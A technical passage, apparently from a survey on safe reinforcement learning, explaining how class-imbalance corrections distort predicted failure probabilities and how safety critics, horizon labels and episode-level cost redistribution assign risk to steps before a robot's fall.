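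## What do corrections for class imbalance do to predicted probabilities?

When falls make up only 0.1% of a log, engineers often give them extra weight in training or discard most of the safe steps. Either change makes a predictor flag more failures, but it also raises the predicted probability of failure at every step, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. The inflated probabilities can still be used to rank steps by risk, but estimating the expected cost J_C requires converting them back first.

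Corrections for class imbalance are needed because a predictor that never predicts failures is useless for training. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives a small example in which a safe action has a reward and cost of 0, and an unsafe action has a reward and cost of 1. The cost head's training data contain no examples of the unsafe event, so it predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. The algorithm raises its penalty on predicted cost after each real violation, but multiplying the penalty by a predicted cost of 0 still gives 0, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action. Extra weight on failures wouldn't help here because there are no examples to weight. It is meant for logs that contain a few failures.

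### The loss and sampling rules

The simplest correction is a positive-class weight w, which changes the loss for a step with label y and prediction p to

−[ w · y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p) ].

A common choice for w is the number of negative examples divided by the number of positive ones, which is about 999 for the walking robot. *SafeDojo* uses this ratio for its task-success classifier because successful frames are sparse in its data.

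Random oversampling puts w copies of each fall in the training data, which gives the same total loss. Random undersampling keeps every fall but only a random fraction β of the safe steps.

SMOTE, a method from 2002, invents new positive examples. It picks a real one, x_i, and one of its five nearest positive neighbours, x_j, and places a new point somewhere on the line between them:

x_new = x_i + λ (x_j − x_i), with λ drawn evenly between 0 and 1.

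Interpolating between logged falls can create mislabelled examples. If the log holds few falls, the nearest neighbours of a robot toppling forwards at 0.3 radians may include one toppling backwards at −0.3 radians. The midpoint between them is an upright robot, which would be labelled "fall".

Focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^g for a failure and by p^g for a safe step, where p is the predicted probability of failure and g is often 2. With g = 2, a safe step with p = 1% keeps only 0.01% of its loss, so the many uneventful steps no longer dominate training.

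The last correction leaves training unchanged and moves the decision threshold to match the base rate, as Campa and colleagues do. This method depends only on the order of the scores, so the scores themselves can be far too high.

### Converting the probabilities back

Take all the logged steps in one particular state, where the true hazard is h. With a weight of w on falls, the average loss there is

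−[ w · h · ln p + (1 − h) · ln(1 − p) ].

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

p / (1 − p) = w · h / (1 − h).

The left side is the predicted odds, and the fraction on the right is the true odds. The weight has multiplied the odds by w. Undersampling leaves h falls for every β(1 − h) safe steps, so it multiplies the odds by 1/β. The true odds are therefore β times the predicted odds, and solving for the hazard gives

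h = βp / (βp + 1 − p).

Balancing the walking robot's log to 50:50 means keeping about one safe step in a thousand, so β is about 0.001.

| Prediction after balancing | True hazard |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 |

Using the left column in a rollout would badly distort cost estimates. With a constant hazard, the balanced predictor gives 0.5 at every step, so the simulated robot falls after two steps on average. In the earlier example of a robot that steps outside its lane on 2% of steps, the ordinary cost per episode drops from 1.90 to 0.04 because episodes end sooner. If a fall costs 1, the estimated total is 1.04, about half the true value of 2.00, even though the predictor exaggerates the probability of a fall five-hundredfold. If a fall costs 10, the estimate is 10.04 when the true value is 2.86.

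Balancing can still improve the predicted probabilities if they are converted back afterwards. In the earlier example, the robot falls on 20% of its stumbles, but a penalty on large weights reduced the estimate to 2.7%. Stumbles make up 0.4% of the original log and about 40% of the balanced one, so the same penalty distorts the estimate much less when the model is trained on balanced data. Training on that data and then applying the conversion formula gives a hazard of about 12% during a stumble. For a target policy that stumbles on 4% of its steps, the estimated risk of a fall in 100 steps rises from 18% to 40%, closer to the true 56%.

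### Where the conversion fails

The formula requires a correction that multiplies the odds by the same factor everywhere. Focal loss doesn't. With g = 2, its best-fitting prediction is about 0.073 for a true hazard of 0.001, and about 0.37 for a true hazard of 0.2. The odds are 78 times too high in the first state and 2.4 times too high in the second. (The order of the predictions stays the same, so a correction curve fitted to other data can still undo the distortion.)

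SMOTE fails because it adds synthetic falls in places where none occurred, and no adjustment to the overall rate can remove them. Undersampling doesn't have this problem because it changes only the ratio of falls to safe steps, not what falls look like.

Very small samples are a problem even with plain undersampling. A log with 34 falls leaves 68 rows after balancing, and a flexible model can't learn reliable probabilities from so few. The conversion then magnifies the model's errors. For example, predictions of 0.98 and 0.99 become hazards of 4.7% and 9.0%. A prediction of exactly 1, which a random forest gives when all its trees predict a fall, stays at 1 however small β is.

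### Resampling in clinical risk models

In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tested class balancing on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and outcomes that affected between 1.9% and 34.9% of cases. They retrained risk models with the classes balanced 1:1 by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, and evaluated every version on data with the original proportions.

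Balancing usually didn't improve the ranking of patients by risk. The typical change in AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking) was between −0.002 and −0.01. The one clear gain was in predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where undersampling raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which is more informative about rare events, fell from 0.22 to 0.19 in the same test. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080 across the three methods.

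Andersen and colleagues also report each model's calibration intercept, which is roughly how far off its predictions are in log-odds. The odds formula can be checked directly against these intercepts. If a share π of the cases are positive, balancing should raise the log-odds of every prediction by ln((1 − π)/π).

| Model and outcome (share of positive cases) | Expected rise | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
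|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, coronary artery disease (11.1%) | 2.08 | 2.12 | 2.08 | 2.05 |
| Neural network, diabetes (13.9%) | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.47 |
| Gradient boosting, death within 48 hours (4.6%) | 3.03 | 3.16 | 0.91 | 0.36 |

The undersampling results closely match the formula for all three models, so the conversion would have removed most of the error. The oversampling and SMOTE results match it for logistic regression but not for gradient boosting, which builds its prediction from many small decision trees. This is probably because trees can isolate the copied or invented cases in small regions and leave the predictions elsewhere almost unchanged. Applying the full conversion to the gradient boosting model trained with SMOTE would divide the odds by 21 when they are only about 1.4 times too high, turning a mild overestimate into a severe underestimate.

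### Resampling in tree ensembles

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the same effects on five public datasets with random forests and gradient boosting. Expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.052 without correction to 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling, while the usual scores for ranking and detection barely changed.

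The worst result came from a dataset with 70 negatives for each positive and only 34 positives, where undersampling raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny training set of about 50 rows, because a control model trained on an equally small random subset had nearly the same error, 0.397. But the control subset was also balanced 1:1, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having few rows from that of a false base rate. A model that learned only the base rate of the balanced data would predict 0.5 for every case and have an error of about 0.49, so the false base rate alone could explain the result.

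Class weights raised the average error only to 0.058, and Liu recommends them when calibrated probabilities are the goal. This advice is risky for the neural networks that usually serve as cost and termination heads because, as derived above, weights shift the odds as much as undersampling does. The random forests in this study probably avoided this shift because their trees grow until each final branch contains a single class, and a branch with only safe cases gives a probability of zero whatever the weights are. Neural networks don't have this property. When Andersen and colleagues oversampled for the diabetes network, which is equivalent to weighting, its Brier score worsened from 0.098 to 0.173.

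### The wider record on SMOTE

Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed the method's first 25 years and ran their own benchmark. SMOTE worsened the Brier score in 470 of 636 combinations of dataset and learning algorithm. It improved AUROC in 49.7% of combinations and the area under the precision-recall curve in 34.3%. It clearly helped only on a score that rewards detecting both classes at the default threshold, which it improved in 83.5% of combinations. With strong learners, however, tuning the threshold on the original data worked better than SMOTE.

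Oversampling doesn't always harm calibration. Intharah and colleagues searched the medical literature for studies that compared calibration with and without oversampling, and found 14. Oversampling made calibration worse in nine, did no harm in four and had mixed results in one. Differences between learning algorithms, like those in the table above, may explain some of the disagreement.

The harm often goes unnoticed. None of the 71 experimental papers in the review's main collection reports a calibration measure, and only 2 of the 110 applied papers that were read in full assess calibration. In 46 of those 110 papers, the researchers resampled the whole dataset before splitting off the test set. For a robot log, this would put copies of the same fall in both the training and test data, and a predictor could score well by memorising them.

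### Can recalibration always repair the damage?

Recalibration fits a curve that converts a model's scores into probabilities, using data with the original class proportions. Liu concludes that a single recalibration step is enough. Two standard methods reduced the calibration error of the SMOTE models from 0.061 to 0.021 and 0.025, and a recalibrated model had the lowest error on every dataset. The odds formula did not reduce the error of gradient boosting with SMOTE (0.090 before, 0.096 after), but a fitted curve reduced it to 0.026.

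According to Intharah and colleagues, a simulation study by Carriero and colleagues (2025) found that recalibration could not always repair the miscalibration. Andersen and colleagues cite the same result and suspect that unrealistic synthetic cases may be the cause, but they did not test recalibration thoroughly.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so the claim that recalibration also repairs undersampling is an extrapolation. Four of the five datasets had fewer than four negative cases per positive one, making them far less imbalanced than a safety log. Liu also didn't recalibrate the model trained on the original data, so the results don't show that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

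Recalibration also can't restore distinctions that the model has lost. Suppose undersampling leaves too few safe steps for a predictor to distinguish a stumble, which has a 20% hazard, from a harmless crouch. If the two are equally common in the log, a correction curve will give both a hazard of 10%. This estimate is calibrated on the log, but it overstates the risk of a target policy that crouches often and never stumbles. Recalibration therefore works well for correcting the overall level of risk, but is much less reliable for a new policy that visits states in different proportions.

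### What reinforcement learning systems do

The robust cross-entropy method of Liu and colleagues (not the Liu who studied tree ensembles) is an early example from 2020. It predicts cost with 400 boosted decision trees. It stores safe and unsafe data in separate buffers, which lets it cap the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in training. If the cap were 10 to 1, β for the walking robot would be about 0.01, and a threshold of 0.5 would mark any step with a true hazard above 1% as a violation.

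This suits the method because its planner treats cost as 0 or 1 and discards action sequences that lead to a predicted violation, so false alarms mostly make it more cautious. In one navigation task, the planner caused 16 violations in the first 10,000 training steps, compared with 184 and 169 for two other planners. All three used the same classifier, so the difference comes from the planner, not the balancing. If the same classifier were used to estimate cost, it would count a 1.1% risk as a certain violation.

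*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) still uses separate buffers, along with a loss that gives unsafe examples more weight the sooner the violation comes. Because the weight varies with the time left before the violation, no single β can convert the output back.

FaST, the data generator by Campa and colleagues, uses balanced class weights in the 50 randomised trees that predict termination. By default, such trees grow until each final branch holds one class, so the score is close to the share of trees that vote for termination, and the weights mainly affect where the trees split. Setting the score cutoff to match the log's termination rate suits synthetic data that is meant to resemble the log, but it assumes the rate that a safety estimate is supposed to find. If a target policy falls five times as often as the behaviour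 policy, resetting the cutoff this way on the target policy's rollouts will still give the behaviour policy's rate.

SafeDreamer (Huang et al.) gives the cost, reward and image losses the same coefficient of 1, with no separate weight for unsafe steps. Unlike a class weight, a coefficient on the whole cost loss multiplies the terms for safe and unsafe steps equally, so it doesn't change the best-fitting probability. Raising it is therefore a safe way to keep the image loss from overwhelming a rare cost signal.

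Even without class weights, small errors in predicted cost add up over an episode. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit for their camera-based tasks at 2 instead of 0, because the cost model can predict a slightly positive cost in a safe state, and a limit of 0 might rule out every plan. Over their 1,000-step episodes, an average error of 0.002 per step would use up the whole limit. A cost head trained on balanced data could easily have an error a hundred times as large.

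Some systems base the weights on something other than class. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) groups episodes by total reward and scales the world model's loss by one over the square root of each group's frequency. For the walking robot, episodes that end in a fall would get about three times the weight of the others. The estimated hazard would rise from 0.001 to only about 0.0028, because the safe steps before each fall get extra weight too. This distorts the hazard less than full balancing does, but it also makes the predicted motion more like the motion in failed episodes.

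*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) weights each example by 1 + 2c, where c is the cost of the failure. A collision, with a cost of 25, therefore counts 51 times as much as a normal sample. If falls had the same weight, the walking robot's estimated hazard would be 4.9% per step, and its estimated risk over 100 steps would be 99% instead of 9.5%. Multiplying these probabilities by a cost of 25 to estimate J_C would then count the severity of the fall twice.

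### Staged training for very rare events

Failures can be much rarer than one step in a thousand. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, developed a method with systems such as self-driving cars in mind and tested it on two simulated tasks, a lunar lander and a two-legged walker. The training data had about 12,600 and 15,600 negative examples for each positive one. The method has three stages:

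1. A ranking model learns to give positive examples higher scores than negative ones. Examples below a cutoff count as having no risk.
2. A classifier trains on the positives and the remaining negatives. One branch uses balanced sampling and focal loss, while the other uses ordinary sampling and the ordinary loss.
3. The last layers train further, using only episodes in which the critical event happened.

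For the lander, the first stage removed 95% of the negatives and kept 99.3% of the positives. After all three stages, the model correctly identified 99.2% of positives and 99.1% of negatives. For the walker, the figures were 93.1% of positives and 91.7% of negatives.

These detection rates are good, but real events are so rare that most alarms would still be false. If the test data were as imbalanced as the training data, the lander model would raise about 118 false alarms for every real event it caught, and the walker model about 1,400. Bai and colleagues don't measure calibration, although they promise accurate probabilities in the title.

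The second and third stages are likely to distort the probabilities. Balanced sampling and focal loss do so for the reasons given above. Training only on episodes that ended badly resembles the earlier mistake of discarding all unfinished episodes, which made the walking robot's estimated hazard twenty times too high.

The filtering in the first stage is more promising for cost estimates. It removes safe steps based on what they look like, whereas undersampling removes them at random. If the filter drops everything except stumbles from the walking robot's log, about 3,800 steps remain, of which 760 are falls. The imbalance shrinks from 999:1 to 4:1, but the hazard during a stumble is still the true 20%, so no conversion is necessary. However, the method treats the other 190 falls as impossible, which lowers the estimated risk over 100 steps from 9.5% to 7.7%. Giving the discarded steps their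 observed hazard of 0.02%, instead of zero, would fix this.

### When to rebalance

Rebalancing makes most sense for alarms. *Uncertainty-Guided Label Rebalancing for CPS Safety Monitoring* (2026) describes monitors that read a short window of data from a drone or similar machine and warn of unsafe states in time for someone to intervene. Such a monitor needs a suitable threshold and probabilities in the right order, but the probabilities themselves can be wrong.

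Even then, balancing sets the threshold without regard to how bad each kind of error is. If a missed fall is M times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the true hazard exceeds 1/(M + 1). A threshold of 0.5 on the balanced predictor corresponds to a true hazard of 0.001, which is right only if a missed fall is 999 times as bad. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold should be about 0.02, but the balanced predictor raises the alarm at a twentieth of that hazard. Training on the original data and choosing the threshold from M avoids this problem.

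Rebalancing also makes training more practical. Most random batches from the walking robot's log contain no falls, and undersampling puts some in nearly every batch while reducing computation. For a cost estimate, it is best to build the conversion into training by passing the network's raw output z through σ(z + ln(1/β)) while it trains on the balanced data, and through σ(z) in rollouts. For the walking robot, ln(1/β) is about 6.9. Random undersampling suits this best because its β is known exactly, but the log must contain enough falls to make a reasonably large balanced sample. SMOTE, focal loss and weights that vary from step to step require a correction curve fitted to untouched data, which uses up some of the few recorded falls. Rebalancing does little to improve a cost estimate if a model trained on the original log already gives stumbles a higher hazard than ordinary steps and its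 predictions add up to the number of falls in held-out episodes.

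## Can one failure label teach a model about the steps before it?

Weighting and resampling change how much each recorded fall counts, but they leave its label on a single step. If the walking robot catches its foot at step 40 and hits the floor at step 44, the log records a cost of 1 at step 44 and 0 at the steps before it. A termination predictor trained on this log correctly learns that the hazard is almost zero when the foot catches, because the robot never hits the floor at that step. This does no harm in a long, accurate rollout, because the dynamics model simulates the robot from the stumble to the floor, where the predictor registers the fall. But many rollouts stop after 15 steps or fail to reproduce the fall, and then predicting at step 40 that a fall is likely would help.

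The examples below use a slower version of the walking robot's stumble. A stumble still leads to a fall one time in five, but the fall now takes four more steps. The robot staggers after 40% of stumbles. Half of the staggering robots topple, and a toppling robot always drops to the floor. Robots that recover are safe from then on.

### Safety critics

A critic is another name for a learned value function, and a safety critic predicts whether a violation is still to come. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one with the recursion

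Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 − c_t) γ E[ Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) ].

The value is 1 in a violating state. In any other state, it is the discount factor γ times the average value one step later. The factor (1 − c_t) excludes everything after the first violation, because the episode ends there. Working backwards from the floor with γ = 0.9, the drop has a value of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the topple 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Only half of the staggers lead to a topple, so a stagger has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.36, and a stumble 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.13.

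| State | True chance of a fall | Critic, γ = 0.99 | Critic, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumble | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Stagger | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Topple | 1 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Drop | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Floor | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A real critic has to learn these values from logged transitions. Training minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the right-hand side of the recursion, using the network's own estimate for the next state. Squared error averages over outcomes, which is useful here because the stumbles that ended well and the ones that ended badly combine into the right proportion. If every value starts at 0, the first round of updates raises only the floor's value to 1, and the stumble's value doesn't rise until the fifth round. Errors also pass back to earlier states. If the network settles on 0.7 for the drop, it will give the stumble 0.14 instead of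 0.20, even without discounting.

Thananjeyan and colleagues note that Q is the probability of a future violation only if γ = 1. Discounting is used anyway because the undiscounted recursion can have many solutions. For a robot that stands still forever, it reduces to Q = Q, which any number satisfies. With γ = 0.9, it becomes Q = 0.9Q, and the only solution is 0. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that the discounted value is exactly the risk for an episode with the extra random endings described earlier, where the episode ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. For the original walking robot, with its constant hazard of 0.001, a critic with γ = 0.9 gives a risk of 0.9%, one with γ = 0.99 gives 9.0%, and one with γ = 0.999 gives 50%. The 9.0% is close to the true 9.5% for a 100-step episode only because random endings with γ = 0.99 come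 after 100 steps on average.

The discount factor γ therefore has to suit the length of the episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the effect of replacing a limit δ on the probability of a violation within T steps with a limit on discounted cost. The true probability can then exceed δ by an amount on the order of δT(1 − γ). If episodes are ten times as long, 1 − γ must be one tenth as large to keep the same guarantee.

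A critic can also do without the discount if it takes the number of remaining steps as an input. Let F_k(s) be the chance of a violation within the next k steps, and let c′ and s′ be the next cost and state. Then

F_k(s) = E[ c′ + (1 − c′) F_{k−1}(s′) ], with F_0 = 0.

For the stumble, F_3 is 0 because the floor is four steps away, and F_4 is 0.20, the true value. Survival analysis uses a closely related method. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) builds on an algorithm that treats the event, such as a death, as a state that nobody leaves, and trains its predictions to agree from one time step to the next.

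A critic of this kind can estimate the chance of failure after a short rollout ends. If a rollout of the original walking robot stops after 15 steps, 1.5% of the simulated robots have fallen. The other 98.5% have an 8.2% chance of falling in the remaining 85 steps, which brings the total to the correct 9.5%. With a discounted critic at γ = 0.9 instead, the total would be only 2.4%.

The expectation in the recursion runs over the actions of one particular policy. To train a critic for the target policy, we can ask that policy what it would do in each logged next state and use the value of that action. This is a real advantage over methods that only look at how logged episodes ended, although the value will be a guess if the log has few examples of the action. (Some critics deliberately overestimate the risk for this reason.)

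A safety critic trained on logged data can reflect the behavior of whoever collected the data. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained safety critics on logs that consisted largely of violations. They describe the critics as calibrated to the data-collecting policy and pessimistic at first. They wanted this initial pessimism because their simulated robots kept learning, and it faded with new data. The method cut violations in unfamiliar conditions by up to half. With a fixed log, there is no new data to correct the pessimism.

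*Recovery RL* also reports results on control. Its robot switches to a backup policy whenever Q exceeds a threshold, and in simulation it traded off task successes and violations 2 to 20 times as efficiently as the next best method. A critic whose values were all a third too low could get the same results with a lower threshold.

### Labels for "fails within H steps"

A more direct approach is to relabel each logged step as 1 if a failure follows within the next H steps and 0 otherwise. An ordinary classifier can then learn these labels without recursion. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* does this for a simulated four-legged robot, with the 0 and 1 swapped.

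With H = 25, counting the current step, the original walking robot's 952 falls produce about 20,800 positive rows. The extra rows make training easier, but those before any one fall are nearly identical, so the log still contains only 952 independent examples.

If a recording stops at step 100 without a fall, nobody knows at step 90 whether the robot would have fallen within 25 steps. Labelling such rows as safe gives an average risk of 2.2%, when the true 25-step risk is 2.5%. Dropping only the rows with an unknown outcome raises the average to 2.8%, because it keeps the late rows that end in a fall and discards the late rows that don't. Dropping steps 77 to 100 of every episode, including those that ended in a fall, gives the correct average.

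The receding-horizon critic multiplies the loss of a positive row by γ^n when the failure is n steps away, on the grounds that a label is less reliable when the failure is distant. But the labels already reflect this uncertainty, since only one stumble in five gets a positive label. With γ = 0.9, a stumble labeled positive has a weight of 0.66, which lowers the best-fitting prediction from 20% to 14%. The critic's resampling distorts the probabilities further, as does its penalty on drops in the safety score during safe stretches. These choices are reasonable for a controller that only needs to intervene early enough.

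The best horizon in that study was 25 steps, or half a second. Shorter horizons missed failures that built up slowly. A 50-step horizon tended to lower both the success rate and the reward, because the critic became harder to train and too cautious on unfamiliar ground. The comparison measured how well the robot walked with the critic's help, so another horizon may be better for estimating risk.

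A within-H prediction is also easy to misuse in a rollout. If we treat the walking robot's 25-step risk of 2.5% as a hazard and apply it at all 100 steps, we count each fall up to 25 times and get an episode risk of 92%. Applying it once per window, at steps 1, 26, 51 and 76, gives the correct 9.5%.

The classifier's labels record what happened when the behaviour policy kept control for the next 25 steps. Unlike a critic's training targets, they can't be recomputed for a different policy. If the target policy recovers better from stumbles, the classifier will still predict the behaviour policy's risk.

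### Redistributing the cost of an episode

Sometimes a log says only that a monitor or a supervisor stopped an episode as unsafe. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, spread this single cost over the earlier steps. Let C be 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one. They train a sequence model Ĉ_t, which reads the episode up to step t and predicts C, and then give each step the change in the prediction:

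c̃_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1} + δ_t.

The prediction before the first step is set to 0. The remainder δ_t is 0 at every step except the last, where it is C − Ĉ_T, the part of the outcome that the model did not predict.

The table shows this for a robot that stumbles and falls. The "rough" model detects the danger late and never with certainty.

| Step | Perfect prediction | Cost | Rough prediction | Cost | Cost if the model always predicts 0 |
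|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stumble | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Stagger | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Topple | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drop | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Floor | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Total | | 1 | | 1 | 1 |

With a perfect model, the penalty goes to the steps that decided the outcome, and hitting the floor adds none because the fall was already certain. The running prediction is the same quantity as an undiscounted critic for the behaviour policy, but it is learned from whole-episode outcomes instead of the Bellman recursion.

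The redistributed costs can be negative, so they are not probabilities. For example, a robot that staggers and then recovers gets costs of 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5, which sum to 0, as they must in a safe episode.

The training loss that Gelo and colleagues print compares Ĉ with C only for the complete episode, so it doesn't force the earlier predictions to be right. Applying the same loss at every step would make each prediction an estimate of the probability that the episode ends badly.

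### What the equivalence proves

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution does not change any policy's expected total cost, so the same policies satisfy the cost limit and the same one is best. When we add up the redistributed costs of an episode, each prediction is added once and subtracted once, so the total is Ĉ_T + (C − Ĉ_T) = C.

The theorem holds for any model, as the paper points out. It guarantees that the totals are right, but it doesn't show that the cost has moved to the right steps. In the last column of the table, a useless model leaves the whole cost on the last step, so redistribution returns the original label. A model that outputs random numbers would also satisfy the theorem.

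It also covers only undiscounted totals, although the paper defines cost with discounting. With γ = 0.9 and discounting from the stumble, the original label gives a total cost of 0.66, while the perfectly redistributed costs give 0.88. A cost limit chosen for one version will not select the same policies in the other.

The bigger problem for a safety estimate is that the remainder requires the true outcome C, which is available for a logged episode but not for a simulated episode of a new policy. Without the remainder, the costs in a rollout add up to Ĉ_T, the sequence model's prediction of whether the episode was unsafe. The guarantee that holds "regardless of prediction accuracy" then no longer applies, and the estimate is only as accurate as the model.

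### Driving and robot-arm tests

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in motorway traffic and a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. Each log had 5,000 episodes. An automatic monitor cut an episode off when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle or the arm entered the sphere. They then trained policies on the logs with four kinds of cost:

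- no cost at all,
- the original label on the last step,
- the output of a "hazard" classifier, which adds the probability that a step belongs to an unsafe episode to the probability that it is the stopping point (trained with focal loss),
- the redistributed cost.

Redistribution reduced violations roughly fivefold across the two tasks. On the motorway, the loss of reward compared with ignoring safety was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), but with five training runs a moderate loss could easily go unnoticed. The reported result for each method comes from the policy with the fewest violations among several trained under different cost limits. Identifying that policy requires running the candidates, which someone with only a log can't do.

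Maps of the learned critics suggest why the method helped. With the original label, the predicted cost was close to zero even when the car was dangerously close to another. With the hazard classifier, the cost fell quickly with distance. With redistributed costs, it rose gradually as the car approached traffic. The improvement held whether the log came from a trained driver, random actions, or a mixture.

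Two further motorway tests used corrupted labels. One moved the marked stopping point by up to 15 steps in either direction. The other mislabelled 20% of the episodes, marking some unsafe episodes as safe and giving some safe ones a stop at a random step. Violations rose more sharply with the original label and the hazard classifier than with redistribution. Shifting the stops probably affected redistribution less because the episode's total cost is still 1, so the sequence model's target doesn't change.

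Flipped labels distort a model's probability estimates. If 20% of the walking robot's 10,000 episodes had the wrong label, the log would contain about 2,570 episodes labeled as falls instead of 952. A well-fitted sequence model would then estimate the average risk at 26% instead of 9.5%. A policy trained on these estimates may still avoid the places it should, because the flips raise the apparent risk nearly everywhere.

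Gelo and colleagues concede that the method finds statistical links between early steps and violations, not causes. Drivers often brake hard just before a near-collision, so the prediction may jump when the car brakes, and the method then assigns the cost to braking. A target policy that brakes early and often would then look dangerous, even though its braking keeps it safe. A critic trained on the same log can make the same mistake if its inputs leave out whatever made the driver brake.

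### Verdicts on whole episodes

Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, also start from labels that say whether an episode was acceptable, but they divide up the probability of staying safe instead of the cost. Their network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors up to step t is the predicted probability of no violation so far. One minus the factor plays the role of the hazard, and the product is the survival formula from earlier. But the labels don't give the step of the violation, so the likelihood of a failed episode is now

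1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_T).

Comparing many episodes can show which steps were to blame for a failure, although a single label can't. In the earlier version of the walking robot, where a stumble has an immediate hazard of 20%, 98% of 100-step episodes with no stumble end safely, compared with 78% of those with one stumble and 63% of those with two. The model can estimate the hazard of a stumble from these figures. But if the robot always throws out its arms when it stumbles, the labels can't show how much of the hazard comes from each. For this reason, Low and colleagues call the factors surrogates and don't claim to recover the true costs.

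Labels at intermediate checkpoints narrow things down. If an episode was acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation happened in between. The network also carries a summary of the episode so far, which it needs because in the benchmark tasks an episode becomes unacceptable when its total cost passes 25. (The hidden-cost model of human stops, described earlier, works with a running total too.)

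To train a policy, Low and colleagues turn each factor into a cost by taking its negative logarithm, and limit the average total cost per episode. Requiring 90% acceptable episodes gives a limit of −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, but this limit is stricter than the requirement itself. Suppose nine in ten of a policy's episodes are certain to be acceptable and the tenth has a 1% chance. The policy meets the 90% requirement, but its average total cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit. For a risk estimate, it is better to average each episode's product of factors, without the logarithm.

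The trained policies stayed under the cost limit of 25, on average, in all 12 tasks. Some exceeded it in tests with only 1,000 labelled episodes. Low and colleagues describe the method as robust to 10% wrong labels, but Hopper's average cost rose from 18 with clean labels to 34 with 5% wrong, 27 with 10% and 49 with 20%, with large differences between runs. The labels in these tests were also fairly dense, with a checkpoint every 20 steps, or 50 in a 1,000-step episode. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, Hopper and a two-legged walker slightly exceeded the limit, but a four-legged robot did not. With 5,000 episodes and a single label at the end of each, two of four tasks exceeded the limit, one with an average cost of 51.

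These tests collected new labels as the policy changed. One could instead fit the same estimator once to a fixed log, but its accuracy would then depend on how closely the target policy's episodes resemble the logged ones.

*OSIL* needs even less information, namely a small set of bad episodes and a large mixed set. Its cost model gives each step a number between 0 and 1, and training compares the total C_N for a short piece of a bad episode with the total C_U for a piece of a mixed one:

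P(the bad piece is worse) = exp(C_N) / (exp(C_N) + exp(C_U)).

The training comparison depends only on the difference between the two pieces' total costs. Suppose the model assigns a cost of 0.6 to each step in bad pieces and 0.2 to each step in mixed pieces. Raising these to 0.8 and 0.4 leaves the comparison's probability unchanged for pieces of equal length, but doubles the estimated cost of an ordinary 100-step episode from 20 to 40. Because the comparison doesn't fix the level of the per-step output, that output can't be read as a probability, even though it lies between 0 and 1. A second loss term gives neighbouring steps of an episode similar internal representations, which helps spread the cost to the steps before a violation but also makes it harder to tell where the danger began.

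The learned totals tracked the true totals well in three of six tasks and partly in the other three. But those tasks are very different from one with a single rare fall. In the walking task, the bad episodes had an average cost of 616 and the mixed ones 125, so violations were common. Results got worse as the number of bad episodes fell from 50 to 5, and as the share of wrongly marked ones rose to 50%.

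### When the log holds a distance

Some logs record how close the robot came to a violation, such as its distance to the nearest obstacle. A 0/1 collision label is the same whether the robot passes a pedestrian at 10 centimetres or 10 metres. With distances, a model can learn from every episode, and near misses show which situations are dangerous even if the log contains no collisions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, use such a margin to train critics for a humanoid robot. Their signal ℓ is positive during a violation and negative otherwise, and the critic predicts the worst value still to come:

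V(s_t) = max( ℓ(s_t), V(s_{t+1}) ).

For collisions, ℓ is −1 when the obstacle is at least twice a chosen minimum distance away, rises to 0 at the minimum distance, and jumps to 1 on contact. If the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and an obstacle is 3, 0.9, 0.55 and 1.2 metres away at four successive steps, ℓ is −1, −0.8, −0.1 and −1, so V is −0.1 at each of the first three steps. V at the first step therefore already reflects the close pass two steps later, even though the obstacle is still 3 metres away.

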